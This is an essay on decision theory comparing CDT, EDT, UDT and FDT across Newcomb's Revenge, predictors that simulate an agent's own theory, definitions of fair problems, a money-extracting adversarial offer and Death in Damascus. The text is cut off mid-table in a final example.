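In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz accepts that an agent who knows the problem is coming should bind itself to taking one box if it can. But he thinks this turns the agent's later self into an automaton that carries out a plan without deciding anything. In the standard problem, the agent gets no warning, so it would have to bind itself in case such a problem ever came up. Extending this idea leads to a rule of always making the choices that successful agents are disposed to make, and Schwarz counts FDT among the theories that develop from it.

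The case for binding oneself so early assumes that the disposition to one-box makes a difference only in Newcomb problems, where one-boxers do better. Schwarz's counterexample is Newcomb's Revenge. The boxes and options are the same, but a demon has tried to find out what the agent would do in the *original* problem. She put a million dollars in the opaque box if she concluded that the agent would take both boxes there, and left it empty if she concluded that the agent would take only one.

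Everyone should take both boxes in Revenge, since the demon ignores what the agent does there. A commenter asked whether an FDT agent wouldn't simply bind itself to take one box in the original problem and both in Revenge. Schwarz replied that everyone takes both in Revenge. An agent committed to one-boxing in the original still leaves Revenge with $1,000, while an agent committed to two-boxing leaves with $1,001,000.

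This demon follows a fixed rule, as Omega does, so a known commitment to taking one box can leave an agent worse off even when no predictor stands to gain from it.

Suppose an agent will meet the original problem with probability p and Revenge otherwise, can tell which one it is in, and takes both boxes in Revenge. If both predictors are infallible, its policy for the original problem earns, on average:

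- One box: p × $1,000,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000
- Two boxes: p × $1,000 + (1 − p) × $1,001,000

One-boxing is better only if p × $999,000 exceeds (1 − p) × $1,000,000, which requires p to be above about 0.5003. The threshold is almost the same with predictors who are right 99% of the time. An agent could protect itself from the predictor who always leaves box B empty by recognising her and taking both boxes. That doesn't work here, because the demon looks at the agent's policy for the other game.

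| | 90% original, 10% Revenge | 10% original, 90% Revenge |
|---|---|---|
| CDT agent | $101,000 | $901,000 |
| EDT agent | $900,100 | $100,900 |
| UDT agent | $900,100 | $901,000 |

The CDT agent takes both boxes everywhere. The EDT agent takes one box whenever it knows it is in the original problem, since by then its choice has no bearing on its payoff in Revenge. The UDT agent chooses its policy from the prior, so it one-boxes in the original only if p is high enough. An FDT agent does the same if MacDermott and colleagues are right that FDT ignores observations when it evaluates options. Schwarz writes that FDT agents are one-boxers and therefore do worse in Revenge. That is true of an FDT agent that reasonably expects mostly Omegas and then meets the demon, but not of one that expects mostly demons.

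The size of the prizes matters as much as how often each game comes up. If the Revenge demon offered $20 million instead of $1 million, one-boxing in the original would be the better policy only if p were above about 0.95.

### Problems that simulate the agent's own theory

Revenge penalises people for what they would do, but a predictor could instead penalise them for the theory they follow. *Problematic Problems for TDT*, a forum post by the user drnickbone, gives a blunt example called Discrimination. TDT (timeless decision theory) is Yudkowsky's forerunner of FDT, and its followers reason about copies of their own decision procedure much as FDT's followers do. In Discrimination, Omega leaves box B empty if it detects that the agent follows TDT, and otherwise puts a million in it.

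The post treats Discrimination as plainly unfair, then offers two problems that are harder to dismiss as unfair because Omega doesn't examine the agent in front of it in either one.

In Problem 1, Omega announces that before the agent came in, it simulated a TDT agent facing the same problem. Omega put $1,000,000 in box B if the simulated agent took one box, and left box B empty if it took both. Box A holds $1,000 either way.

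A TDT agent knows that its choice and the simulated choice come from the same computation. If it took both boxes, the simulated agent would too, and the real agent would get only $1,000. It therefore takes one box and earns $1,000,000. A CDT agent takes both boxes and earns $1,001,000, because the million is there whenever the simulated TDT agent takes one box. An EDT agent can work out what the simulated agent did, take both boxes and earn the same amount. The difference is only $1,000, but Omega could put almost $1,000,000 in box A, and then the CDT and EDT agents would earn nearly twice as much as the TDT agent.

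Problem 2 has ten numbered boxes, one of which contains $1,000,000, and the agent may take only one. Omega says that it simulated a TDT agent on this problem many times and put the money in the box the agent was least likely to take, using the lowest number to break ties. Ten probabilities that add up to 1 can't all be above 10%, so the TDT agent has at most a 10% chance of winning. It gets that chance by picking each box with equal probability. Omega then breaks the tie by putting the money in box 1, so any other agent who can follow this reasoning takes box 1 and wins every time. The TDT agent averages $100,000, and with a thousand boxes it would average $1,000.

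Both announcements look circular because Omega, which is always truthful, must also have told the simulated agent about a simulation. That suggests another simulation inside the first, and so on without end. Omega can avoid this by saying that either it has already run the simulation or the listener is the simulated agent. The simulated agent then needs only a description of the problem, so the program can finish. Agents who know that they don't follow TDT can rule out being the simulated one.

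### Attempts at a repair

Randomising is the usual defence against an opponent who tries to guess an agent's choice. Suppose Omega simulates an agent choosing between two boxes and puts $100 in the box the simulated agent doesn't choose. If the agent tosses a private coin, it wins the $100 half the time, and no other agent can expect to do better.

In Problem 2 this isn't enough, because Omega responds to the odds themselves. Choosing every box with equal odds already gives the TDT agent its 10% chance of winning, and everyone else can use the rule for ties to work out where the money is. The TDT agent could make itself very slightly less likely to choose one box than the others. Omega would then put the money in that box, and rivals would have to calculate the odds just as precisely to find it. That might burden the rivals, but the TDT agent would still win at most 10% of the time.

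Randomising hurts the TDT agent in Problem 1. If the agent takes one box with probability s and the simulated agent randomises independently, box B is full with probability s. The TDT agent then averages s × $1,000,000 + (1 − s) × $1,000, so each percentage point added to its probability of two-boxing costs it $9,990 on average.

Another idea, from commenters on *Problematic Problems for TDT*, is TDT-prime, a program that differs from TDT only in some way that should be irrelevant. If Omega reveals the code it simulated, TDT-prime can see that the code isn't its own. It works out that the simulated agent took one box, so it takes both and earns $1,001,000.

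One worry is that programs that treat such small differences as important might stop cooperating with each other in the prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. A commenter replied with two programs, Alice and Bob, that are identical except for a comment giving each one's name. In the prisoner's dilemma, each faces the same program under another name, so their situations mirror each other and both cooperate. When Omega has simulated Alice, their situations differ because the simulated Alice was looking at its own code, while Bob is looking at Alice's. Bob can therefore take both boxes without implying that Alice did.

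This may preserve cooperation, but Alice still earns $1,000 less than Bob, and Omega can simulate Bob next time. For every variant of TDT, there is a problem built around that variant on which CDT agents and all the other variants do better.

Omega can also reveal less, saying only that the simulated agent followed TDT. Bob may then be unable to tell whether the name in its code distinguishes it from the simulated agent. Let c be the agent's credence that its choice and the simulated choice go together. One-boxing gains $999,000 if they do and loses $1,000 if they don't, so it is worthwhile when c is above 0.1%. One commenter's conclusion, that an agent needs to take one box if there is any chance that it is the simulated one, is therefore slightly too strong.

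In Problem 2, TDT agents might divide themselves into two groups by adding a random bit to each agent's code. One group always takes box 1 and the other always takes box 2. If Omega simulates an agent from only one group, it puts the money in the box that the other group takes, so a TDT agent has a 50% chance of being in the winning group. But if Omega simulates agents from both groups, it puts the money in box 3, which neither group takes, and every TDT agent loses.

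*Problematic Problems for TDT* also discusses whether a TDT agent expecting such problems should rewrite itself as a CDT agent. In Problem 1, this earns an extra $1,000 if the simulated agent starts out in the room and has no chance to rewrite itself. If the simulation also covers the earlier period, the simulated agent rewrites itself too and takes both boxes, so everyone gets $1,000. Even when rewriting works, it is awkward for TDT, because TDT agents weren't supposed to need to modify themselves.

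A further variant makes it harder to argue that Omega singles out TDT. Omega tosses a coin and simulates a CDT agent on heads and a TDT agent on tails. The simulated CDT agent takes both boxes and the simulated TDT agent takes only box B, so box B is full half the time. A real CDT agent averages $501,000 and a real TDT agent averages $500,000.

The TDT agent can't improve on this by copying the CDT agent, since both would then get $1,000. Whatever CDT agents do, a TDT agent averages $499,000 more by taking one box than by taking both. The CDT agent earns more because it benefits from TDT's one-boxing and also takes the extra $1,000.

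### What makes a test fair

To disregard some of these losses, defenders of TDT and FDT need a reason that doesn't also excuse CDT's loss in Newcomb's problem. Yudkowsky proposes that a fair problem should be *decision-determined*. The rule that sets an agent's payoff may refer only to the choices the agent makes in decisions it actually faces during the problem, not to its algorithm, name or genes. Newcomb's problem meets this condition because the only thing about the agent that matters is which boxes it takes.

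Causal theorists can prefer a narrower condition. Yudkowsky calls a problem *action-determined* if its mechanism depends only on actions the agent has already performed. No agent outperforms a CDT agent on these problems. Newcomb's problem isn't one of them, because the predictor acts on a choice the agent hasn't yet made.

The condition is about how a problem works, so a problem can fail it even if everyone who made the same choice got the same result. Suppose a vaccine is harmful only to people with a certain gene, and by coincidence everyone who has tried it had the gene. They all did equally badly, but someone without the gene would still be foolish to avoid the vaccine. Yudkowsky also points out that Nozick's original problem fails the condition. In a footnote, Nozick has the predictor leave box B empty for anyone she expects to decide by tossing a coin, so she responds to how people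 choose as well as what they choose.

Yudkowsky and Soares define a fair problem more loosely, as one where the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on its behaviour in the problem at hand. They report that they couldn't construct an intuitively fair problem in which FDT loses to a rival, but they leave open whether anyone can formalise fairness satisfactorily.

Revenge is fair if fairness requires only that payoffs depend on what an agent does or would do, and not on its method, because the demon leaves the box empty for everyone who would take one box in the original problem, whatever their reasons. It is unfair under the stricter definitions, because an agent in Revenge may never face the original problem. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a mind reader who pays a million dollars only to agents who would two-box in Newcomb's problem. They set the case aside because, in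 their view, it punishes an agent for rational behaviour in a different problem.

Schwarz doesn't see why this makes Revenge less fair. Newcomb's predictor gives a million to people she believes are disposed to take one box, and the Revenge demon does the same for people disposed to take two. He finds the cases "completely analogous". A defender can reply that agents in Newcomb's problem get the million by what they do in it, while nothing an agent does in Revenge makes any difference to the opaque box. But this will only persuade people who already reject CDT, because causal theorists think nothing the agent does in Newcomb's problem makes a difference to the opaque box either.

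Read literally, the stricter definition also excludes the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, which Yudkowsky would want to include. In that version, the predictor predicts what the agent would do if it saw the million. An agent who finds box B empty never faces that decision, so the problem isn't decision-determined under this definition. Yudkowsky thinks that any reflectively consistent theory, meaning one whose followers wouldn't want to replace it, must recommend taking one box there.

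One could say that the full box and the empty box are two branches of one problem. But then the original problem and Revenge could be two branches of one problem as well, as they were in the calculation with p. An agent could also play them one after the other. Suppose it knows that it will play the original today and Revenge tomorrow, both with infallible predictors:

- One box today, both tomorrow: $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $1,001,000
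- Both boxes on both days: $1,000 + $1,001,000 = $1,002,000

Now the agent faces every decision the predictors ask about, so the combined problem is decision-determined. CDT, EDT and UDT agents all take both boxes on both days. An agent unconditionally committed to one-boxing loses $1,000.

Schwarz seems to be right that Revenge isn't unfair in any deep way. It looks unfair mainly when people consider it separately from the problem it refers to. When the two are combined, UDT does no worse than its rivals, so the example counts more against a fixed habit of one-boxing than against the theories that usually recommend one-boxing.

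Problems 1 and 2 also pass the simple test of fairness, because any two agents who take the same boxes get the same money, whatever theory they follow. Even so, they affect TDT agents much as Discrimination does. One commenter on *Problematic Problems for TDT* argued that TDT agents aren't really facing the same problem as everyone else. Other agents know they aren't the simulated agent, but TDT agents don't, because of the theory they follow and whatever they decide. Another commenter agreed that this was unfair but said that Yudkowsky's definition didn't capture it.

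Yudkowsky and Soares describe a similar difficulty in a footnote. They imagine keeping a copy of an FDT agent called Fiona and punishing anyone who acts as the copy does. Fiona always loses, while a CDT agent called Carl might win. They think the fair comparison is between Fiona's result here and Carl's result in a game with a copy of Carl, but they don't know how to find the matching game in general.

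The matching game for Problem 1 is easy to find. Omega simulates a CDT agent, which takes both boxes, so box B is empty and nobody can get more than $1,000.

| | TDT agent earns | CDT agent earns |
|---|---|---|
| Omega simulates a TDT agent | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Omega simulates a CDT agent | $1,000 | $1,000 |

A TDT agent earns $1,000,000 in the game built around TDT, and a CDT agent earns $1,000 in the game built around CDT. TDT does far better by this comparison, although it never earns more than CDT in either game.

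In the CDT version of Problem 2, a CDT agent can't settle on a choice. The odds it arrives at determine which box holds the money. CDT then recommends taking that box for certain, but the box would then no longer be the least likely choice, so the money would be in another one. However the agent finally chooses, it can't win more than 10% of the time, so it does no better than a TDT agent in the original Problem 2.

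### Trust and revenge

If fairness doesn't settle which losses matter, it may be more useful to ask which problems agents are likely to meet. Schwarz thinks Revenge and Newcomb's problem are about equally far-fetched, so we can't say which disposition would do better without more information about the world. A commenter on his post disagrees, arguing that people judge each other's character all the time to decide how far to trust someone, and that a trustworthy person gets a large benefit in return for passing up a small gain. The commenter thinks demons who reward the opposite disposition are much rarer.

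Yudkowsky makes a similar argument using Derek Parfit's hitchhiker. A selfish driver finds someone stranded in the desert. Driving them to safety costs her $20 in food and petrol, so she will do it only if she expects them to pay her $100 afterwards. If she can see in the traveller's face that they won't pay once they are safe, she leaves them there. She only wants to make a profit, not to reward any theory of choice, and she doesn't have to be a perfect judge of character. Yudkowsky argues that if even the smallest blush influences her, CDT gets the expected values wrong, though perhaps only slightly.

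However, much everyday trust depends on reputation, which CDT can handle. A CDT agent may pay the driver today so that other people will trust it tomorrow. Yudkowsky accepts this, but says his argument applies to whatever other people can tell about an agent beyond its past actions. A reply under Schwarz's post adds that real people also care about integrity, morality and each other, so Newcomb-like problems may be common only if we assume that people care only about money or the like.

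Some people reward the opposite disposition. An employer who wants staff to break promises to customers might pay more to the people the driver would leave in the desert. Nomega, another predictor, similarly pays agents that would refuse to pay Omega. Still, the commenter is probably right about ordinary life, because most people would rather deal with someone they can trust, while the Revenge demon gets nothing for her million dollars. If the prizes are equal, trust-like problems need to be only slightly more common than Revenge-like ones for one-boxing to be the better policy. That they are more common is an empirical claim, and it could be false for an agent in an unusual environment.

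### Why no theory wins everywhere

If predictors can reward or punish theories by name, no decision theory can earn the most on every problem. For any theory T, a predictor could give $1,000,000 to everyone who doesn't follow T and nothing to anyone who does, and T's followers couldn't do anything about it. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that "dominance of that form is impossible", but they don't think this shows which theory is better for making decisions.

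No theory wins everywhere even if payoffs may depend only on what agents do. Suppose there are two possible acts, and the predictor works out which of them T recommends in this same problem. She pays $1 for that act and $2 for the other. Everyone who performs the same act gets the same payment, but T's followers get $1 and a machine that always performs the other act gets $2. If T recommends private randomisation, the predictor can add more acts and pay only for the one that T's followers are least likely to perform, as Omega does in Problem 2. The adversarial offer, in which a seller hides money in boxes she predicts a buyer won't choose, works in much the same way.

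If someone told T's followers which act pays $2, they would choose it. But they would then have information that the simulated agent lacked, and the predictor could design a new problem around agents who follow T and have that information. The machine gets $2 because it happens to do something that the predictor knows T's followers won't do, not because it is better at making decisions.

Showing that some other agent earns more on a problem of this kind is therefore a poor criticism of a theory. A commenter on *Problematic Problems for TDT* distinguishes winning as much as possible from winning the most of all possible agents. If the predictor in Newcomb's problem gave every CDT agent a billion dollars for taking part, a TDT agent couldn't match that, but it should still try to leave with $1,000,000 instead of $1,000.

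Another commenter thinks these problems become troubling when the agent that wins on them also does well in everyday situations. Many agents that win on a specially designed problem do badly in everyday ones. For example, an agent that always does the opposite of what a traditional rationalist would do gets the million in Newcomb's problem by taking one box, but it also takes the smaller piece of cake when offered a choice of two.

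## Hidden prizes and Death in Damascus: when being predictable costs money

No decision theory can earn the most on every problem, but a good one might at least stop its followers from handing over money when they could refuse and lose nothing. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a predictor who gets CDT agents to do this. Unlike the demon in Newcomb's Revenge, she profits from them, so she has a reason to seek them out.

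### The adversarial offer

A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may take one or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer wouldn't take, so both boxes hold $3 if she predicted no purchase. Her predictions are right 75% of the time, and both sides know this. The buyer cares only about its average winnings and has no way of choosing at random that she can't foresee.

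Whichever box the buyer takes, there is a 75% chance that the seller foresaw it and left that box empty. The buyer therefore loses an average of $0.25 per purchase (0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25), and the seller gains the same amount.

A CDT agent calculates differently, because its choice can't affect what the seller did yesterday. Let p₀, p₁ and p₂ be its credences that she predicted no purchase, box 1 and box 2, with p₀ + p₁ + p₂ = 1.

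- Box 1 holds money if she predicted box 2 or no purchase, which has probability p₀ + p₂.
- Box 2 holds money if she predicted box 1 or no purchase, which has probability p₀ + p₁.

These two probabilities add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one of them is one half or more. The corresponding box has expected contents of at least 0.5 × $3 = $1.50, a gain of at least $0.50 after the price. Declining is worth $0, so the CDT agent buys a box.

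Suppose the buyer is 60% confident that the seller predicted box 1 and 40% that she predicted box 2. It expects a net gain of 0.6 × $3 − $1 = $0.80 from box 2, so it buys that box. But taking box 2 is evidence that she predicted box 2. As Oesterheld and Conitzer point out, once the buyer has paid, it agrees with the seller that the box is worth less than a dollar.

An EDT agent evaluates each act conditional on taking it. Either purchase has an expected value of −$0.25 and declining has a value of $0, so it declines. A UDT agent has made no relevant observation, so it compares the same three options as policies and also declines.

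Declining also looks odd, because a seller who correctly foresees it puts $3 in both boxes. If her mistakes are split equally between the two other predictions, an agent that declines should think each box is 87.5% likely to be full, and so worth about $2.63. A causal theorist can complain that the EDT agent is passing up an expected gain of $1.63, much as one-boxers give up $1,000. The evidential theorist will answer that agents who buy a box usually get an empty one.

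The seller can profit with much less than 75% accuracy. A CDT agent always buys one of the two boxes, so the seller would predict correctly half the time by guessing. If she is right with probability ½ + ε, she can profit by putting any amount between $2 and $2/(1 − 2ε) in the box she expects the buyer to leave. At 51% accuracy, she could use $2.02 and make about a cent per sale on average. Many people are at least this predictable. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention a rock-paper-scissors program that had reportedly played about 2.2 million rounds by October 2020 and won 61% more often than it lost.

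### A certain loss over two days

An expected loss of $0.25 may not trouble a causal theorist much, since the two sides disagree about how to calculate expected payoffs. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore add an earlier step that makes the loss certain. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, she offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for $0.20. The buyer can't commit on Monday to what it will do on Tuesday.

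A CDT agent knows on Monday that it will buy a box on Tuesday. It treats that purchase like any other future event and expects to lose $0.25 on it, so it pays $0.20 on Monday to avoid the purchase. It could have kept its money by refusing both offers. Philosophers call this a Dutch book because the agent is certain to lose money overall through deals it willingly accepts. An EDT agent expects to decline on Tuesday, so it pays nothing on Monday. But an EDT agent that expected to follow CDT on Tuesday would also pay, so the problem is what CDT recommends on Tuesday.

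One possible defence comes from *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, a blog post in which Schwarz discusses a two-step puzzle by the philosopher Arif Ahmed. In Ahmed's puzzle, a Newcomb predictor puts $100 in the opaque box if she expects one-boxing, and the transparent box is empty. After choosing, the agent must bet on whether the predictor was right. Betting that she was right wins $25 or loses $75, and betting that she was wrong wins $75 or loses $25. A CDT agent may take one box and then bet that she was right, although taking both boxes and betting that she was wrong would have paid $50 more whatever she had predicted.

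Schwarz replies that an agent controls only its present choice and should treat its later choices as another person's. Two people can each choose rationally in a prisoner's dilemma and still end up worse off than they might have been, and he thinks the same can happen to one agent at two times.

In the box example, this explains why the buyer pays on Monday, just as you might well pay $0.20 to stop a friend from losing $0.25 of your money. But it doesn't explain why buying a box on Tuesday is a good idea.

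Oesterheld and Conitzer have another reason to find this inconsistency worse than others. In Newcomb's problem, CDT's advice changes once the agent can no longer influence the prediction, and in the transparent version EDT's advice changes once the agent sees the boxes. Between Monday and Tuesday, the buyer neither loses influence over the prediction, which the seller made on Sunday, nor learns anything new about the boxes. The only change is that a future choice becomes a present one, though Schwarz would presumably say that this is the change that matters.

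One could also change CDT so that on Tuesday the agent follows the plan it would have chosen on Monday. This avoids the certain loss, because buying nothing is plainly better than paying $0.20 to buy nothing. But if the agent faces only the original offer, it has no earlier plan to follow and still buys a box. Oesterheld and Conitzer also ask what the modified theory would recommend if Monday's offer went instead to the buyer's wife, who shares his bank account and his decision theory.

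### Death in Damascus

The buyer's problem is a version of Death in Damascus, which Allan Gibbard and William Harper introduced in 1978 while developing CDT. A man meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised, then says he will come for the man tomorrow. The man flees to Aleppo, and Death finds him there the next day. Death explains that he was surprised to see the man in Damascus because he knew they had an appointment in Aleppo.

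In Gibbard and Harper's problem, Death works from an appointment book based on highly reliable predictions made weeks ahead. A man will die if and only if the book names the city he is in tomorrow. Suppose he knows all this, the predictions are 99% accurate, and he values survival at 10 and death at 0.

If he starts out 60% confident that the book says Damascus, then going to Aleppo is worth 6 and staying is worth 4. CDT therefore recommends Aleppo. But intending to go there is evidence that the book says Aleppo, and this reverses the recommendation:

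| The man is sure he will | Aleppo is worth | Damascus is worth |
|---|---|---|
| Go to Aleppo | 0.1 | 9.9 |
| Stay in Damascus | 9.9 | 0.1 |

An EDT agent evaluates each city on the assumption that it goes there. Each is worth 0.1, so it doesn't care which it chooses, and forming an intention gives it no reason to change. If the camel to Aleppo costs 1, it stays in Damascus. Soares and Levinstein (2017), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, offer FDT as a theory that avoids the counterexamples to both CDT and EDT. An FDT agent also expects Death in whichever city it picks, so it too stays in Damascus rather than paying for the camel.

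People can also make money from a CDT agent here. *Death in Damascus*, a discussion on the AI safety research website Alignment Forum, adds a $1 ticket that pays $11 if the agent survives. A CDT agent that thinks it has an even chance of surviving values the ticket at $5.50 and buys it. Once it has chosen a city, it realises that Death is almost certainly there. If Death is infallible, the ticket is now worthless, so the seller could buy it back for a cent and make $0.99.

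### Deliberating until beliefs and choice agree

Causal theorists often reply that these examples stop the agent's reasoning too early. In *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, Armendt (2019) argues that CDT gives good advice for whatever beliefs the agent has at the time. When the man comes to expect that he will go to Aleppo, his beliefs about the appointment book change, and CDT's advice should change with them. If he has to act before he finishes deliberating, he should do whatever looks best then.

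The philosopher Brian Skyrms modeled what happens if the man keeps deliberating. At each step, he becomes more inclined towards an act that looks better than his present mixture of inclinations. Large steps can make him swing back and forth, but as the steps get smaller he settles at equal inclinations to stay and to go. Both cities then look worth 5 to him, so he has no reason to lean further either way.

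James Joyce, another defender of CDT, thinks the man shouldn't act before he gets there. *Making equilibrium CDT into FDT in one+ easy step* quotes his principle of Full Information, which requires agents to use all freely available evidence about what their acts are likely to cause. The man's own inclinations are such evidence, so he has to keep taking them into account until he learns nothing new from them. The post argues that Joyce's theory is already partly FDT, and that adding one causally irrelevant step would make it fully FDT.

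Frank Arntzenius goes further than Joyce and holds that an ideally rational person would start at the balanced point. Armendt thinks both requirements are too strict, because deliberation takes time and the balanced point can be hard to find. For instance, if the camel costs 1 and Death is 99% accurate, the two cities look equally good when the man is about 55% inclined to stay, not at even odds. But all three can accept the simple practical rule that an agent that sees its deliberation heading for a tie should just pick.

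This doesn't save the buyer. If it leans towards one box, the other looks better, so it ends up undecided between them. At that point each box still looks like a gain of at least $0.50, so the buyer picks one. If the seller can predict the pick 75% of the time, she makes the same profit as before.

A causal theorist can still dispute that the buyer should obviously decline. Armendt makes a similar objection to an example by Andy Egan, in which Mary is thinking of shooting her rival. Hitting him is worth 10, missing is worth −10, and not shooting is worth 0. A brain lesion causes both murder attempts and bad aim. Mary doesn't expect to shoot, so she thinks she probably lacks the lesion and would hit, and CDT recommends shooting. But once she intends to shoot, she has evidence that she would miss, so Egan concludes that shooting is irrational. Armendt answers that Egan stops Mary's deliberation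 at an arbitrary point, because if she now intends not to shoot, she again has evidence that she would hit.

In the same way, a causal theorist who intends to decline has evidence that both boxes are full, which gives her a reason to buy instead. Nobody profits from Mary's indecision, but the seller makes an average of $0.25 from every buyer who ends up making a predictable purchase.

### Denying the beliefs or changing the theory

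Another defence is that the buyer couldn't have the beliefs the example requires. If it knew it would take box 1, and trusted the seller, it would expect box 1 to be empty and take box 2 instead, so it can't know what it will do. But the argument only requires the buyer to have some credences about the seller's prediction, and for any credences that add up to 1, at least one box looks worth buying.

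Another objection is that nobody can predict a true CDT agent, because it would always outthink the predictor or act too erratically. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that a seller with the source code of a deterministic program could run it and predict its choices perfectly. It would be strange to conclude that no such program can therefore follow CDT. They also consider the objection that CDT isn't meant for cases like this, but the adversarial offer closely resembles Newcomb's problem, which CDT's defenders think CDT handles well.

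Some causal theorists add a condition called ratifiability. A choice is ratifiable if it still looks best once the agent knows it will make that choice. Taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem is ratifiable. In the adversarial offer, an agent without a private coin has no ratifiable option, because expecting to choose either box makes the other look better, and expecting to decline makes both look better than declining.

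Another repair, which Oesterheld and Conitzer take seriously, lets the buyer consider several sets of probabilities and judge each act by its lowest expected payoff across them. If box 1 is probably empty under one set and box 2 is probably empty under another, buying either box looks bad and the buyer declines. The buyer can still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, since this pays $1,000 more under any set of probabilities.

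But this seems to work only if the buyer ignores its own intention. A buyer that knows it will decline and trusts the seller's 75% accuracy should think each box is at least 75% likely to be full. Buying a box then has an expected value of at least 0.75 × $3 − $1 = $1.25, so the buyer has a reason to change its mind.

Risk aversion faces the same difficulty. Solomon's *Risk averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated* combines deliberation with philosopher Lara Buchak's theory, in which agents can give the better outcomes of a gamble less weight than their probabilities. Suppose a buyer weights the better outcome by the square of its probability. Buying a $1 box with a 50% chance of holding $3 is then worth 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25 to it, so it declines. But if it expects to decline, it should think the chance is 87.5%, which squares to about 0.77, so buying looks like a gain of about $1.30.

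### A coin the predictor can't foresee

If the man in Damascus chose his city by tossing a fair coin whose outcome Death couldn't predict, Death would be in the same city only half the time, and the man's expected payoff would rise from 0.1 to 5. A buyer that tossed such a coin to choose between the two boxes would find $3 at least half the time and gain at least $0.50 on average.

The buyer could do even better if the seller acts on the choice she considers most likely. If the buyer declines 34% of the time and takes each box 33% of the time, the seller would predict no purchase and fill both boxes. The buyer would then gain $2 in 66% of cases, or $1.32 on average.

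EDT and UDT agents randomise privately in these games if they can, and would pay to do so. CDT agents have less reason to. In an example of Ahmed's, the man can pay a small fee to let an unpredictable coin choose his city. If he is evenly undecided, each city is worth 5 by CDT and the coin is worth 5 minus the fee, so a CDT agent doesn't pay and goes to a city where Death is very likely waiting.

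Schwarz objects in *Dicing with death* that this assumes Death can't foresee the coin but can foresee how the man will resolve his indecision. If CDT leaves the man undecided, something other than further reasoning has to break the tie, and Schwarz asks what happens if Death can or can't predict it. Assuming for now that a CDT agent remains undecided, and writing d for the fee, the payoffs against an otherwise infallible Death are:

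| Death can foresee | CDT agent | EDT agent |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the coin nor the tie-break | 5 | 5 − d |
| The coin only | 5 | 0 |
| The tie-break only | 0 | 5 − d |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

CDT does better than EDT in the first two rows because the comparison gives only the CDT agent an unpredictable tie-break. This tie-break is in effect a free private coin, and an EDT agent that could leave its choice to the same mechanism would do so.

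The third row is harder for CDT. Schwarz argues that CDT wouldn't recommend indecision there, because an undecided man can be certain he will die, while going straight to either city seems to give him an even chance of survival. But if he settles on one city, the other looks better. If he settles on tossing the coin, going straight to Aleppo seems to offer the same chance without the fee. So CDT has no stable recommendation.

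Schwarz doesn't think it is obvious that the man should use the coin. Suppose using it meant losing both his arms. A man who was sure he would use it would see that he could go straight to Aleppo instead, with the same chance of survival, and keep his arms. An evidential theorist would answer that men who go straight to Aleppo nearly always die there. Schwarz grants that if we rank the unstable options by how good each looks when the agent has settled on it, tossing the coin comes first.

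Even a free coin may not protect a CDT agent. CDT never strictly prefers tossing the coin unless the toss itself has a good effect, so an agent can follow CDT and still break ties alphabetically, and the seller can predict that choice. The seller can also put an extra cent in box 1, and then it isn't clear that the buyer should be indifferent between the boxes.

### Newcomb's problem and Nozick's clause

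The earlier strategy of taking one box 51% of the time in Newcomb's problem also depends on private randomisation. If the predictor fills the opaque box whenever one-boxing is the more likely act, the average payoff approaches $1,000,500 as the chance of one-boxing falls towards one half.

The predictor can also make mistakes without reducing this advantage. *Cheating Omega* considers an agent that tosses two coins and takes both boxes only if both come up tails, which is worth $250 more than one-boxing. If the predictor works out which act is likelier and then reverses her prediction 1% of the time, one-boxing is worth $990,000 and the two-toss strategy is worth $990,250. If she reverses it 49.9% of the time, both amounts are much smaller but the difference is still $250.

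In Nozick's footnote, the predictor leaves the box empty for agents who toss coins, which removes this gain. The agent then gets $1,000 if the toss comes out for both boxes and nothing if it comes out for one. At nearly even odds it averages a little under $500, compared with $1,000,000 for simply taking one box. The predictor only has to foresee that the agent will toss a coin, not how it will land. Foreseeing the toss may be no harder than predicting any other decision.

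Commenters on *Cheating Omega* suggest gentler rules. The predictor could require at least a 99.95% chance of one-boxing, which would limit the gain to $0.50. Or she could reduce the million in proportion to the chance of two-boxing, so that the agent would lose more than it gained by randomising.

The seller and Death can use versions of Nozick's clause as well. The seller can leave both boxes empty if she predicts a coin toss. Armendt mentions a version by Paul Weirich in which Death would know that the man had randomised and abandon his appointment to find him wherever he was. The following table gives the best average payoff for an EDT or UDT agent when the predictor is otherwise infallible and, if the agent may randomise, acts on the likeliest choice:

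| | No private coin | Private randomisation | Private randomisation, with a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial offer | $0 | Just under $1.33 | $0 |
| Death in Damascus | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Newcomb's problem | $1,000,000 | Just under $1,000,500 | $1,000,000 |

Such penalties depend on how the agent chooses, so the problem is unfair under the stricter definitions. Still, the odds an agent sets are arguably part of its behaviour, and a seller who wants to make money has no reason to care whether the problem is fair.

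A penalty that depends only on a prediction can lose the seller a sale. If the CDT agent thinks she predicted that it would toss a coin, it will think both boxes are empty and buy nothing. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore suggest that she watch the buyer and remove the money if she sees it randomise. Tossing the coin would then *cause* the boxes to be empty, so a CDT agent wouldn't toss it. It would choose a box without randomising, and she could still make $0.25 per sale.

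### When no choice is stable

In *Decision problems without equilibria*, Schwarz considers what CDT should recommend if Death can also predict how indecision will end. In one example, Death is right 60% of the time about people who choose a city outright and always right about people who remain undecided. The man therefore has a 40% chance of survival if he chooses outright and none if he remains undecided. He would surely do better to choose, although whichever city he picks, the other will look better. Schwarz is tempted to let him choose anyway, which would mean giving up the requirement that a rational choice be ratifiable, at least in this case.

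A further example makes the requirement look more harmful. The god Dionysos predicts whether the man will go to Aleppo, stay in Damascus or go to Homs, even if the man's choice comes from indecision. If Dionysos predicted Aleppo or Damascus, he will be waiting with a mildly unpleasant experience. If he predicted Homs, he will release a gas that kills everyone in Aleppo and Damascus. If the man goes to Homs, another god will torture him there, whatever Dionysos predicted.

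| | Predicted Aleppo | Predicted Damascus | Predicted Homs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aleppo | −1 | 0 | −25 |
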